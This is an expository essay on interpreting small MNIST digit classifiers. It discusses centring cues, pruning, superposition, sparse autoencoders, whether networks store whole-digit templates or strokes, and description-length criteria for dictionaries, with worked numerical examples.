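It remains one reader's interpretation, based on the drawings and a few example digits. One could test it by moving each test 7 up until its top and bottom margins are equal, which is 3 rows for the simplified 7, and running the trained network on the shifted images. If the bottom tip was ruling out 1, the score for 1 should rise. Any shift disturbs a network whose weights are tied to particular pixels, so a fair test would also move the 7s the same distance in other directions. Moving them down by a row, for example, should not raise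 the score for 1. One could also add a little ink below the foot of a real 1 and see whether the score for 1 falls sharply, or train a new network on digits centred by their bounding boxes and see whether neurons at the edges still matter.

Nobody seems to have published such a test for this network, and the available evidence on centring is indirect. LeCun and colleagues report that the error of a network with 300 hidden neurons fell from 4.7% to 3.6% when its training set included randomly shifted, scaled and skewed copies of the digits. Random shifts blur the differences in margins, so one might expect them to hurt a network that depended heavily on exact margins. But the test digits were still centred, and the extra training images may have helped more than the blurring hurt.

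*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* compares two classifiers without a hidden layer, one trained with the ordinary objective and the other with harmonic loss. The ordinary objective left noticeable weights on the outer pixels. Harmonic loss made the weight images look like whole digits, with weights of almost exactly zero on most outer pixels, and the accuracy was practically the same, at 92.49%. So a classifier can do this well with little weight at the edges. But some of those outer pixels are blank in nearly every image, so their weights would hardly affect accuracy under either objective.

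Two studies from 2026 removed the centring. In one of them, *Pixel-Translation-Equivariant Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks via Fourier Multiplexers*, Chirkov and Lobanov argue that networks without convolution can do well on centred digits because the preprocessing favours them. They shrank the digits to 16 by 16 pixels and placed them on a 32 by 32 grid with random shifts of up to 8 pixels in each direction. A convolutional network clearly outperformed a fully connected one on these images. This shows that fixed positions help fully connected networks, but not that the margins do, because random shifts disrupt stroke detectors and templates as much as they disrupt detectors that rely on the margins. Centring by bounding box would change only the margins and keep positions roughly fixed.

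Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, used random shifts on exactly the pair in question. They trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to separate 1s from 7s, then kept only a few of the neurons. To choose them, they recorded whether each neuron's activation was positive or negative on every image and looked for the subset that preserved most of the information in the full pattern. The measure was

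S = Σ p(φ) log [p(φ) / q(φ)]

where p(φ) is the share of images with pattern φ, and q(φ) is the share one would estimate from the retained neurons alone, by dividing the images evenly among all the full patterns that fit. A smaller S means less lost information. When they kept between about 3 and 12 neurons, the chosen subsets were usually more accurate than most random subsets of the same size. With only two neurons, every subset did poorly. A small network can therefore learn this pair without digits in fixed positions, so the distance of a 7's tip from the edge is not the only usable cue. Mele and colleagues do not describe what the surviving neurons respond to, and a network trained on centred digits might still take the easier route.

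### What pruning may change

Even a complete drawing describes only the pruned network. This matters with lottery-ticket pruning because step 4 discards everything the surviving weights had learned. The 539 weights in the drawing were then retrained without the other 25,893. The original network got at least 450 more test digits right, and it may have recognised them in ways that the pruned network has too few weights to reproduce.

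Böhm and colleagues also pruned a network that balances a pole on a moving cart, which gives a simple example of the problem. The pruned network ignored the cart's velocity and still achieved the maximum score. So the task doesn't require the velocity, but the unpruned network may still have used it.

Pruning without retraining keeps a network closer to the original. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2025) applies this method to small networks that distinguish two digits. More similar digits required more hidden neurons for reliable results, from 4 for 0 and 1 to between 12 and 24 for 4 and 9. Kumar then removed up to 95% of the weights in one step, with very little loss of accuracy in most cases. At 95%, a network with 24 hidden neurons for 4 and 9 would keep about 940 of its 18,840 weights, an average of 39 per hidden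 neuron. In the networks Kumar checked, every hidden neuron was active on at least one validation image, so the remaining calculation was spread over the whole layer.

Kumar also claims that pruning preserved the network's reasoning. The evidence is a set of saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence the output for a given image. On a correctly classified digit, the map highlighted the same strokes before and after pruning. This match is encouraging, but similar maps can come from different calculations, and a few examples are not a causal test of stroke detectors.

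In one of Kumar's examples, the network mistook a 4 for a 9, and the map gave little importance to the crossbar but highlighted the upper stem and the empty space beside it. Kumar takes this as a failure to use the distinguishing feature. But the lower edge of a 9's loop often lies about where a 4 has its crossbar, and the clearest difference between the two digits is whether the top is closed, so the empty space near the top may have been the right region to use.

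Larger networks can also use redundant cues that tests on ordinary digits don't reveal. When Kumar blanked out a random 7-by-7-pixel patch in images of 4s and 9s, networks with 64 hidden neurons scored 0.862 on F1, a measure that combines missed digits and false alarms, while those with 24 scored 0.847. Although Kumar compared networks of different sizes, not pruned and unpruned versions of one network, the result suggests that similar accuracy on clean digits is weak evidence that two networks use the same cues.

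Work on larger models gives further reason for caution. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports that further pruning can change a node's function in language models trained with few weights. Zhang (2026) found that sparsity in a vision transformer, a type of large image network, reduced the number of connections in its circuits by a factor of up to 2.5, but did not make individual neurons more selective or their features easier to interpret.

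The drawings stop being useful even for fairly small networks. Böhm and colleagues tried the method on a convolutional digit network with three layers of small filters followed by one fully connected layer. They pruned its 29,742 weights to 187, far fewer than in the readable network, and accuracy fell to 80%. The graph for the digit 7's score alone still had 1,659 nodes. Convolution applies each filter at every position, so one remaining weight in the first layer can be used in hundreds of multiplications, and the graph may need a separate node for each.

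## Searching hidden layers for features and finding whole digits

Pruning makes a network easier to interpret by changing it. One can instead leave the weights unchanged and examine directions in activation space that don't correspond to single neurons. Some of these directions might be interpretable even if no single neuron is.

### More features than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that it would be convenient if each neuron in an image classifier fired only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Many real neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

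One explanation is the *superposition* hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. In a layer of 64 neurons, at most 64 directions can be at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Learning Interpretable Features with Sparse Auto-Encoders*, a student's course project, explains. Features along such directions interfere with each other slightly, which does little harm if only a few are active at once. Each neuron then takes part in many features, and its weight image mixes them together.

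Very small test networks do behave this way. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier finding that a network with only two hidden neurons arranged five rarely active features like the corners of a pentagon.

Mixed neurons do not prove superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with four mutually exclusive features, which here can be the digits 0, 1, 4 and 7 in equal numbers. Suppose the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If it fires only for 0s, the network identifies every 0 but cannot tell the other three digits apart, and its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer) is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both 0s and 1s, the network always narrows the digit to two candidates, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours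 the mixed neuron, even though one neuron leaves no room for overlapping directions. Some digit neurons may be hard to interpret for this reason rather than because of superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that searches the activations of the first one for useful directions. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder takes the activations aⱼ of a hidden layer and computes one number for each candidate feature:

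fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ + Σⱼ uᵢⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ))

A decoder then rebuilds the activations from a dictionary of directions dᵢ, each of length 1:

â = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

The offset b is the same for every image. The dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Training adjusts the encoder, the dictionary and the offsets to minimise

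‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any one image. λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accurate reconstruction. The *L0* is the average number of features active on an image.

Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 0.7 on some image, the offset is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild the activations together, with a total feature activation of 1.4. The diagonal direction can do it alone with an activation of about 1. The reconstruction is equally good, so the penalty favours the diagonal. (In the same way, it can favour one entry for a whole digit over several entries for its strokes.)

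To find a feature's effect on the answer, one multiplies its direction by the network's outgoing weights. For the last hidden layer, the *logit weight* of feature i for digit k is

Σⱼ vₖⱼ dᵢⱼ

and the feature adds fᵢ times this amount to the logit. Take a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). If the two neurons have outgoing weights of 3 and −2 to the digit 7, and of 1 and 2 to the digit 4, the feature's logit weight is 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2 for 7 and 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 for 4. The first neuron on its own counts mainly towards 7, but the feature supports 4. In earlier layers the effect also passes through further nonlinear steps, so this sum is only an approximation.

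The autoencoder learns only from the activations, not the outgoing weights, so Bricken and colleagues warn that its features could reflect patterns in the data that the network does not use. They treat sensible logit weights as a check. This check can overstate a feature's importance, for example if its activations are too small to matter or if it is active only when other features already rule out the answers it supports. The researchers therefore also subtracted single features from the activations and reran the rest of the network. As they expected, removing a feature for Arabic script made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

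### Templates without strokes

Before that work on language models, Adam Jermyn and four colleagues at Anthropic had tried dictionary learning on MNIST, expecting it to be easier. It was harder than they expected and they moved on, but they published a short account of their results in January 2024. They trained fully connected networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 rectified neurons each, then searched the activations with several dictionary-learning algorithms and many settings.

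The features often looked interpretable, and each clearly belonged to one digit. Many digits had several features, each for a slightly different way of drawing the digit. The logit weights matched the digits, so a feature for 0 raised the probability of 0. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned to match templates. They had also considered that the features might be edges, lines and loops at different positions, as they would expect in the early layers of a convolutional network, but they found none.

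This is the most direct evidence for templates in small digit networks, but it is informal. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The account does not name the algorithms or describe any test in which a feature was missing from the activations.

### Why templates could share neurons

The researchers give two reasons to expect templates. First, a network without a hidden layer has only one template per digit, and having several is a natural improvement. Second, an image contains only one digit, so at most one template should apply at a time, which means templates can overlap in superposition with very little interference.

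Suppose two neurons represent three templates, with a slanted 7 in the direction (1, 0), a looped 2 in the direction (0, 1) and an open 4 in the direction (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both 7s and 4s, and the second to both 2s and 4s. Each template's score is the overlap between its direction and the activations.

| Image | Activations | Score for slanted 7 | Score for looped 2 | Score for open 4 |
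|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted 7 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Looped 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Open 4 | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 7 and 2 together | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The highest score is correct for every image of a single digit. It is wrong only in the last row, where a 7 and a 2 together look like a 4, and MNIST has no images of two digits together.

Suppose the same three directions stand for a top bar, a left stem and a closed loop. A 5 has a top bar and a short left stem, so its activations are (1, 1), and the closed loop gets the highest score even though a 5 doesn't have one. Parts of digits regularly occur together, which makes it riskier for them to share neurons.

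Other work gives this argument some support. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their language model that responds to several non-English languages, and they point out that languages are also close to mutually exclusive. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues studied networks that sort or reverse short sequences, which probably need most of their features on every input. As they reduced the number of neurons, performance collapsed before any superposition appeared.

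But the argument explains only why templates could be stored in few neurons, not why a network would learn them. Parts can also share neurons if each one is rare enough, and most strokes at a particular place and slant are absent from most digits. Templates are also less exclusive than they seem, because handwriting varies continuously. If a scrawl lies halfway between the 7 and the 2 and its activations are (0.5, 0.5), the 7 and the 2 each score 0.5 but the 4 scores 0.7, so the network classifies it as a 4. One could look for such errors by gradually turning one digit into another and checking whether a third digit's logit rises along the way.

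### Stored templates or groups of similar images

The Anthropic researchers were unsure whether they had found "true features" or only clusters of similar images. If a network stored exactly 40 templates, the reconstruction error should fall steeply as the dictionary grows to 40 entries and then level off. The researchers hoped to see such an elbow when they varied the number of features and the sparsity, but they found none.

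Good reconstruction also required either an enormous dictionary, comparable in size to the dataset, or many active features on each image. Both are close to solutions that explain nothing. A dictionary with 60,000 entries could hold the activations for every training image and rebuild each one perfectly with a single active feature. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one entry per neuron can rebuild any activations exactly, but its features are just the neurons. A useful dictionary would need to be moderate in size and rebuild each image's activations with low error from only a few active features.

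A dictionary as large as the dataset could, in principle, accurately describe a network that had memorised its training images. Henighan and colleagues saw something like this in networks with two hidden neurons and 10,000 possible input features. After training on a small dataset, the individual examples formed a regular polygon in activation space. After training on a large one, five general features formed the polygon instead. In a follow-up on the same page, Jermyn found that the switch from examples to features came once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data. Common strokes and common ways of drawing a digit appear in MNIST far more often than that, so this result gives no reason to prefer templates to parts. But it does make pure memorisation unlikely, and so does the accuracy of networks this size, which classify most new digits correctly.

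Dictionary methods can find a natural number of features in some cases. Bereska and colleagues measured the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total feature activation. Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on an artificial task with a limited number of meaningful features, and varied the dictionary from half to 16 times the width of the layer. With a sparsity weight λ of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With λ at 0.01 it kept rising, because the autoencoder split features into ever finer ones. F is not the reconstruction error, but the result suggests that a missing elbow is a fair reason for doubt, provided the penalty was strong enough.

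Bereska and colleagues also applied the method to MNIST classifiers with 8 to 512 hidden neurons. Training on images altered to mislead the classifier lowered F in narrow networks and raised it in wide ones. They report the number of effective features but not what the features looked like. They recommend using F only for comparisons, since it is hard to know whether a larger dictionary is "discovering or creating features".

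The Anthropic researchers considered the matching logit weights their best evidence that the features were real. These weights do show that the features are relevant to the output, but one would see the same match for almost any cluster of correctly classified images. Take a group of 0s and average their activations in the last hidden layer to get āⱼ. The average logit for digit k is then

cₖ + Σⱼ vₖⱼ āⱼ

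where cₖ is the bias. Every image in the group has a higher logit for 0 than for any other digit, so the average does too. Apart from the biases, the direction ā must therefore have its largest logit weight for 0. This would hold even for a group of 0s picked at random. (Subtracting an offset first, as a sparse autoencoder does, changes the numbers but should usually leave 0 in front.)

Similar features can appear without any classifier. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder directly on MNIST images, with 1,000 dictionary entries each. The standard kind, with rectified features and a penalty on their total activation, learned entries that looked like whole digits. Three others, which limit the active features in different ways, such as keeping only the ten largest, learned pen strokes. All were trained on the same data,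 so the difference came from the method.

The fifth autoencoder learned both strokes and whole digits. It selects the dictionary entry that best fits the image, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. Its most frequently used entries were strokes, while those with the highest average activation looked like idealised digits. It tended to choose the digits first and then correct them with strokes. On a 0 with an extra line inside it, two entries were enough to recover the overall shape and the line. The standard autoencoder did not reproduce the line, probably because its dictionary had few strokes.

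A standard sparse autoencoder would have found whole digits in the raw pixels as well, which weakens the case that the classifiers in Anthropic's note stored templates but does not refute it. The Anthropic researchers used several algorithms, and none of them found strokes. That may reflect something about the networks, but strokes are also harder to find in activations than in pixels. The image of a digit is roughly the sum of its strokes, whereas the rectified neurons respond to combinations of ink, so a stroke may affect them differently depending on what else is in the image. A dictionary that adds up fixed directions could miss such a stroke even if the network used it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. If a crossbar at one exact height almost always came with the same stem, the two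 could end up as one dictionary entry.

An untrained network would be a useful comparison. If a dictionary found equally clear templates in the activations of a network with random weights, the templates would have to come from the images. Nobody seems to have published this test for digit dictionaries, but *More findings on maximal data dimension* reports a related one. It measures how far an image with activations hᵢ can have a direction to itself:

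D*ᵢ = maxᵥ (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

The sum runs over all images. If some direction v responds only to image i, D* is 1. If ten images with identical activations share their best direction and no other image responds to it, each gets 1/10. In an MNIST classifier, unusual images had high values, and most images shared directions with others. But the curve of values and the order of the images were nearly the same with random starting weights as after training. The post treats this as a puzzle and allows that the measure may be flawed. Still, the result fits the idea that groups in activation space largely reflect which images resemble each other. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives a similar warning about the type of network behind language models.

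On balance, the dictionaries show that activations in small digit networks group images by how people draw each digit, but not that the networks use those groups as separate units to compute their answers.

### Later dictionaries of digits

There seems to be no published replication of Anthropic's digit experiments. The closest is the student project mentioned above, which trained a four-layer classifier and expanded a layer of 64 neurons into 256 features. On one randomly chosen input, 38 of the 64 neurons had activations above 0.3, compared with 7 of the 256 features. The student tried several ways of visualising the features but did not find them much more interpretable than the neurons.

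That seems to conflict with Anthropic's clear templates, although the two projects may have used different autoencoder settings and visualisations. To test whether the features carry the information the classifier needs, the student trained new connections directly from the features of one layer to those of the next, and replaced two of the original layers with them. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 94%. The network still classifies most digits correctly, but its error rate almost triples, so the features miss some of the information it needs.

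Dictionary-like methods do find shared parts in networks that draw digits. In *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025) trained a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and redraw the digit from them. Only some of these numbers are active for any given image. An extra training term uses the digit labels to encourage images of the same digit to activate the same numbers.

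The researchers varied each number to see how the drawing changed. In all ten digits, one number controlled the thickness of the strokes and another controlled the slant. Others affected only a few digits. One set the size of the lower loop or bowl in 3, 5 and 8, and another moved the point where the horizontal and vertical strokes of a 4 or 9 meet. The number for the lower loop comes close to representing a part, since it describes one piece of a digit and applies to several digits. The labels alone cannot explain this sharing, because the extra training term does not reward sharing between different digits, and even without that term the model had a number for the size of the lower bowl in 3 and 5.

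These interpretations rest on looking at the drawings, but changing a number and watching the output is a causal test. Anthropic's note does not describe such a test for its templates. However, the result applies to a different task. A network that redraws an 8 makes a smaller error if it records the size of the lower loop, but a classifier gains nothing from that information if the logit for 8 is already well ahead of the others.

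## Strokes as the shortest description of a digit

Much of the older evidence for strokes also comes from networks that learned to model or redraw digits rather than classify them. More recent work offers a reason why strokes suit redrawing, by treating a dictionary of features as a code and counting the bits needed to send a digit with it.

### From strokes to digits, layer by layer

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to know which image would activate a given neuron most strongly. Instead of searching the dataset for it, they computed it. If h(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, the image they looked for is

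x* = arg max h(x), with ‖x‖ = ρ

The condition fixes the overall strength of the image, ‖x‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), because otherwise darker ink alone could keep raising the activation. In the first hidden layer, the activation depends only on the weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. For a fixed ‖x‖, this sum is largest when the image is proportional to the weights, so x* is the weight image.

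The weights of deeper neurons can't be shown as an image, so Erhan and colleagues started with random pixels, calculated how a small change in each would affect the neuron's activation, and adjusted all the pixels slightly to raise it. They rescaled the image and repeated the process until the activation stopped growing. Different starting pixels can lead to different final images, so they tried nine random starts for each neuron. To their surprise, most led to roughly the same image. Each image also activated its own neuron much more than it activated most others.

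The method therefore gave stable pictures, but the networks were not classifiers. They were stacked denoising autoencoders and deep belief nets, and both kinds had three hidden layers and learned without labels from 2.5 million randomly distorted MNIST digits. Each layer of a stacked denoising autoencoder learns to restore its input after noise has corrupted it. In a deep belief net, each layer learns a statistical model of the layer below, and the finished network can generate new digits.

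The pictures became more complicated from layer to layer, and some of the third-layer pictures looked like what the paper calls "pseudo-digits". *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, summarises the result a little more neatly, as lines and curves in early layers and entire digits in late ones, though the original paper reports only that some third-layer neurons looked like digits.

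What a neuron seemed to represent also depended on how the researchers visualised it. For neurons in the second layer of the deep belief net, they kept one neuron switched on while the network generated digits, then averaged the results. The averages looked like a digit or two overlaid digits, while the optimised images for the same neurons looked more like pieces of digits. Erhan and colleagues suspect that the optimised images are more accurate, since many other neurons help to shape a generated digit. That seems right, but an optimised image shows only what activates the neuron most strongly, which may be quite unlike any real digit. Its pixels could even take values outside the range found in images of real digits.

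A year later, the same group's *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) compared these networks with ordinary classifiers. The group first trained a deep belief net to model the digits, then trained it further to classify them. The first layer appeared to detect strokes, the second parts of digits and the third entire digits. Training on labels for 7.5 million updates made no visible difference to the first layer and changed the third most. A network trained only to classify digits, starting from random weights, still had localised features in its first layer, but its second and third layers were harder to interpret and had little in common with those of the other network.

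The networks in this comparison were of the same general type and used the same images, but they differed in what they learned to do first. The familiar progression from strokes to parts to digits appeared clearly only in the network that had learned to model the images. Judging the pictures by eye gives only weak evidence that the classifier had no parts, because a part shared by several neurons can be hidden in a mixed-up picture. Still, the result is enough reason not to assume that a classifier learns this progression on its own.

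### Fewer active features, longer strokes

Even among networks that redraw digits, the size of the pieces depends on the settings. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST images. For each image, the autoencoder keeps the k largest activations, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the digit from those k.

With k = 100, the features were very small, local pieces of ink. With k = 40, they were longer strokes, since fewer of them had to cover the same digit. With k = 10, they were so large that they no longer divided the digit into parts.

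When k is small from the start, training tends to assign some units to groups of similar digits, much as a clustering method would. Those units repeatedly have activations among the k largest for the same digits, while other units never do and so never learn. Makhzani and Frey dealt with this by starting at k = 100 and gradually lowering k over the first half of training.

The number of active features cannot be all that matters. Costa and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, also kept the ten largest of 1,000 features and found pen strokes. The two groups may have trained their autoencoders differently, or they may have disagreed about when a long stroke counts as a digit. Still, Makhzani and Frey's series shows that changing only the number of active features can take a dictionary from fragments to strokes to something close to whole digits. Without some further criterion, there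 is no reason to call any one of these dictionaries the right one.

### Counting the bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose such a criterion. Imagine sending a digit to someone who already has the dictionary. The sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver adds them up to rebuild the image. The *description length* is the number of bits this takes, and among dictionaries that rebuild the image equally well, the best is the one with the shortest description length. They give an approximate upper bound:

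DL ≲ L0 (B + log₂ D)

Here DL is the description length of one image, L0 is the average number of active features, B is the number of bits for each active feature's value, and D is the number of entries in the dictionary. Identifying one entry takes log₂ D bits, so each active feature takes B + log₂ D bits. The actual description is usually shorter, because the order of the features doesn't matter and common features can have shorter codes.

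For instance, describing an image with 20 active features from a dictionary of 1,000, at 5 bits per value, takes at most about 20 × (5 + 9.97) = 299 bits. Sending all 784 pixels at 5 bits each would take 3,920 bits.

If the dictionary contained all 60,000 training images, describing a new digit would take only about 21 bits, with 5 for one value and 15.9 for the index of the most similar stored image. But the receiver would get a poor copy, so Ayonrinde and colleagues compared only autoencoders with the same reconstruction error on test images.

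At equal error, using fewer active features usually requires a larger dictionary. If L0 in the example dropped from 20 to 18, the bound would fall only if the new dictionary had fewer than about 3,200 entries, since 18 × (5 + log₂ 3,200) is about 299, as before. Using fewer, larger features lowers the bound as long as the dictionary can grow more slowly than this, and the bound reaches its minimum when the dictionary no longer can.

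To find that point, Ayonrinde and colleagues fixed a mean squared error of 0.0150 and trained autoencoders with various values of L0 and D until they reached it. They then rounded the activations more and more coarsely and found that keeping about 5 bits per active value barely changed the error. They also replaced the rough bound with a closer estimate, calculated from how often each feature took each of its rounded values.

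The results fell into three groups:

- Narrow dictionaries with many active features contained small fragments that could belong to many digits. With still more active features, the entries began to look like principal components, which cover the whole image. The values of all these features took up most of the bits.
- Wide dictionaries with few active features contained entries close to complete digits. Most of the cost now came from specifying which entries were active.
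- The shortest descriptions came from dictionaries in between, whose entries looked like long line segments or strokes.

The paper illustrates each group with a random sample of features, from very common to rare, which is better than choosing the clearest examples. It says that the strokes "could apply to multiple digits", but doesn't report how many digits activated each one. That number matters because a long stroke that appears only in 7s would be a fragment of a 7 rather than a part that several digits share.

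Ayonrinde and colleagues trained these autoencoders directly on the digit images, without a classifier, although the paper's title mentions neural activations. The result therefore shows that strokes are an efficient way to describe MNIST digits to a certain accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a classifier uses strokes.

The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* adds that the near-complete digit features looked noisy because the researchers had to stop training early to keep the autoencoder from overfitting. The wide dictionaries may therefore have had too little data. With millions of digits to learn from, a wide dictionary might reach the required error with fewer entries or fewer active features, and the shortest description might then use larger pieces.

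### Two loops or three digits

A small example shows how close the contest between parts and templates can be. It follows a toy model in the same paper. Suppose all ten digits are equally common and perfectly regular, with an upper loop in 8 and 9 and a lower loop in 6 and 8. (The example leaves out the loop of the 0 and all the other strokes.) A feature is either on or off. If it is on with probability p, sending its state takes on average

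H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits, provided one sends the states of many digits together.

A dictionary of parts has one entry for each of the two loops. Each loop occurs in two of the ten digits, so the description takes 2H(0.2) = 1.44 bits per digit, and L0 is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A dictionary of templates has one entry each for 6, 8 and 9, so the description takes 3H(0.1) = 1.41 bits per digit, and L0 is 0.3.

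The templates are always sparser in this setup, because an 8 activates two loops but only one template. The difference in L0 is the share of 8s, which is 0.1. But the two dictionaries need almost the same number of bits. Both encode whether the digit is a 6, an 8, a 9 or something else, and a code that sent this in one go would need 1.36 bits with either dictionary. The remaining bits come from sending each feature separately, which Ayonrinde and colleagues accept because they want features that people can understand one at a time.

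How often the loops occur together determines which dictionary gives a slightly shorter description. If 8s made up only 4% of digits, and 6s and 9s 16% each, each loop would still occur in 20% of digits, but one loop would no longer make the other more likely. The parts would still take 1.44 bits and the templates would take 1.51. The 8 needs its own entry only if the two loops occur together much more often than they would by chance.

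Now suppose people draw each loop in k equally common styles, and choose the two styles in an 8 independently. Storing the parts takes 2k entries, k for each loop. Storing the templates takes k entries for 6s, k for 9s and k² for the combinations in 8s, or k² + 2k in total.

| Styles per loop (k) | Loop entries | Template entries | Bits with loops | Bits with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
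| 5 | 10 | 35 | 2.42 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 20 | 120 | 2.83 | 2.76 |

Loops and templates stay within 0.08 bits per digit of each other however large k becomes, and L0 remains 0.4 for loops and 0.3 for templates, but the size of the dictionary changes. With ten styles, the templates need 100 more entries than the loops. If each entry has 784 pixels and each pixel takes 5 bits, that is 392,000 extra bits. Templates save about 0.07 bits per digit, so it would take more than five million digits to make up for the larger dictionary, and MNIST has only 70,000.

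(One could shorten the template dictionary by describing each 8 as the sum of two loops, but that would bring the parts back in.)

### Feature splitting

Adding a separate entry for the 8 is a simple case of *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. Some splitting is useful. If one feature covers both round and narrow upper loops, two features can reproduce them more accurately. A separate entry for two loops that are already in the dictionary adds no accuracy, but training that penalizes the number of active features still favors it. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite an example from language models, where Bricken and colleagues found dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

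Minimizing description length limits this kind of splitting but doesn't rule it out. In the first version of the loop example, with one style per loop, a separate entry for the 8 shortens the description slightly if the length of the dictionary isn't counted. So parts don't always give the shortest description, but they do when the pieces combine fairly freely and each has many variants, which is roughly how one would expect handwriting to behave.

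A dictionary can also contain both kinds of feature in a hierarchy. Ayonrinde and colleagues use the example of animals and birds, but the upper loop works just as well. The sender first states whether the digit has an upper loop and, only if it does, whether it is an 8 or a 9. This takes H(0.2) + 0.2 × H(0.5) = 0.92 bits, slightly less than the 2H(0.1) = 0.94 bits for separate 8 and 9 features. However, L0 rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so optimizing only for sparsity would never produce the hierarchy. In such a dictionary the loop is a part that two digits share, and the 8 is a refinement of it. The autoencoders in the digit experiment had no such hierarchy built in, so their features were limited to one size of piece or another.

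### What "simplest" depends on

The near tie between loops and templates assumes that features are only on or off. Ink also varies in darkness, so each active feature may need a value. At 5 bits per value, the loops need another 0.4 × 5 = 2 bits per digit and the templates another 1.5. Templates then save about half a bit per digit instead of 0.04, and more precise values widen the gap. But a template has only one value for both loops of an 8. If some people press harder on the upper loop, the template reproduces their 8s less accurately, and fixing this takes either more templates or two separate loops. The templates' advantage therefore depends on whether the parts of a digit vary in darkness together.

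In a comment on the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, a reader asked whether features that are only on or off could be encoded in fewer bits than those with finely graded values. The researchers replied that their closer estimate already allows for this, since an on-off feature takes at most one bit. The single number B in the bound is therefore a simplification.

The permitted error matters too. If the receiver needs only a rough likeness, a handful of average digits will do. If every speck of ink must be right, even a large set of strokes will leave errors that only small fragments can fix. The same reader asked whether one dictionary might be best at a low number of bits and another at a high number. The researchers expected this in at least some cases but had not tested it rigorously. Strokes gave the shortest description at an error of 0.0150, but we don't know from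 the experiment how wide a range of errors this holds for.

Then there is the dictionary itself. Anthropic's researchers had already suggested, in a May 2023 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online publication, that one might define features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". They write the activations A as a product,

A = SD

where S records which features are active on each input and D is now the whole dictionary rather than its size. They would count the information in both S and D. Ayonrinde and colleagues count only the first, on the grounds that one sends the dictionary once and then reuses it for every image, so its share of the cost becomes negligible in a large dataset.

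MNIST is hardly large enough to make the dictionary's size negligible. At 5 bits per pixel, a dictionary of 1,000 entries takes 3.92 million bits, or 65 bits for each of the 60,000 training images. A dictionary of 10,000 entries takes 653 bits per image, more than twice the 299 bits for the features themselves in the earlier example. A good code could shrink these figures, particularly for strokes, which leave most of the grid blank. Counting the dictionary would add the most bits for near-complete digits, which need the largest dictionaries, but strokes give shorter descriptions than those even when it is left out. Leaving it out favours strokes over small fragments, which need fewer entries, so a full count might move the minimum towards somewhat shorter strokes.

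### Whether a classifier needs a short description

These calculations all measure how well one can redraw the digit. Mean squared error weights every pixel equally, but some pixels matter much more than others for identifying the digit. If 0.0150 is an average over pixels with values from 0 to 1, the total squared error per image is about 0.015 × 784 ≈ 12, the same as if twelve blank pixels had turned fully black. The gap at the top of an open 4 can be smaller than twelve pixels, so a description could stay within the limit and still turn some 4s into 9s. It could also use many bits to record line thickness, which is irrelevant to identifying the digit.

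A classifier's training objective rewards only the right answer. It has no penalty for active features or dictionary size, and no reward for redrawing the image. The shortest description that preserves the answer is the name of the digit, which takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits if the ten digits are equally common. That is about a hundredth of the 299 bits in the earlier example.

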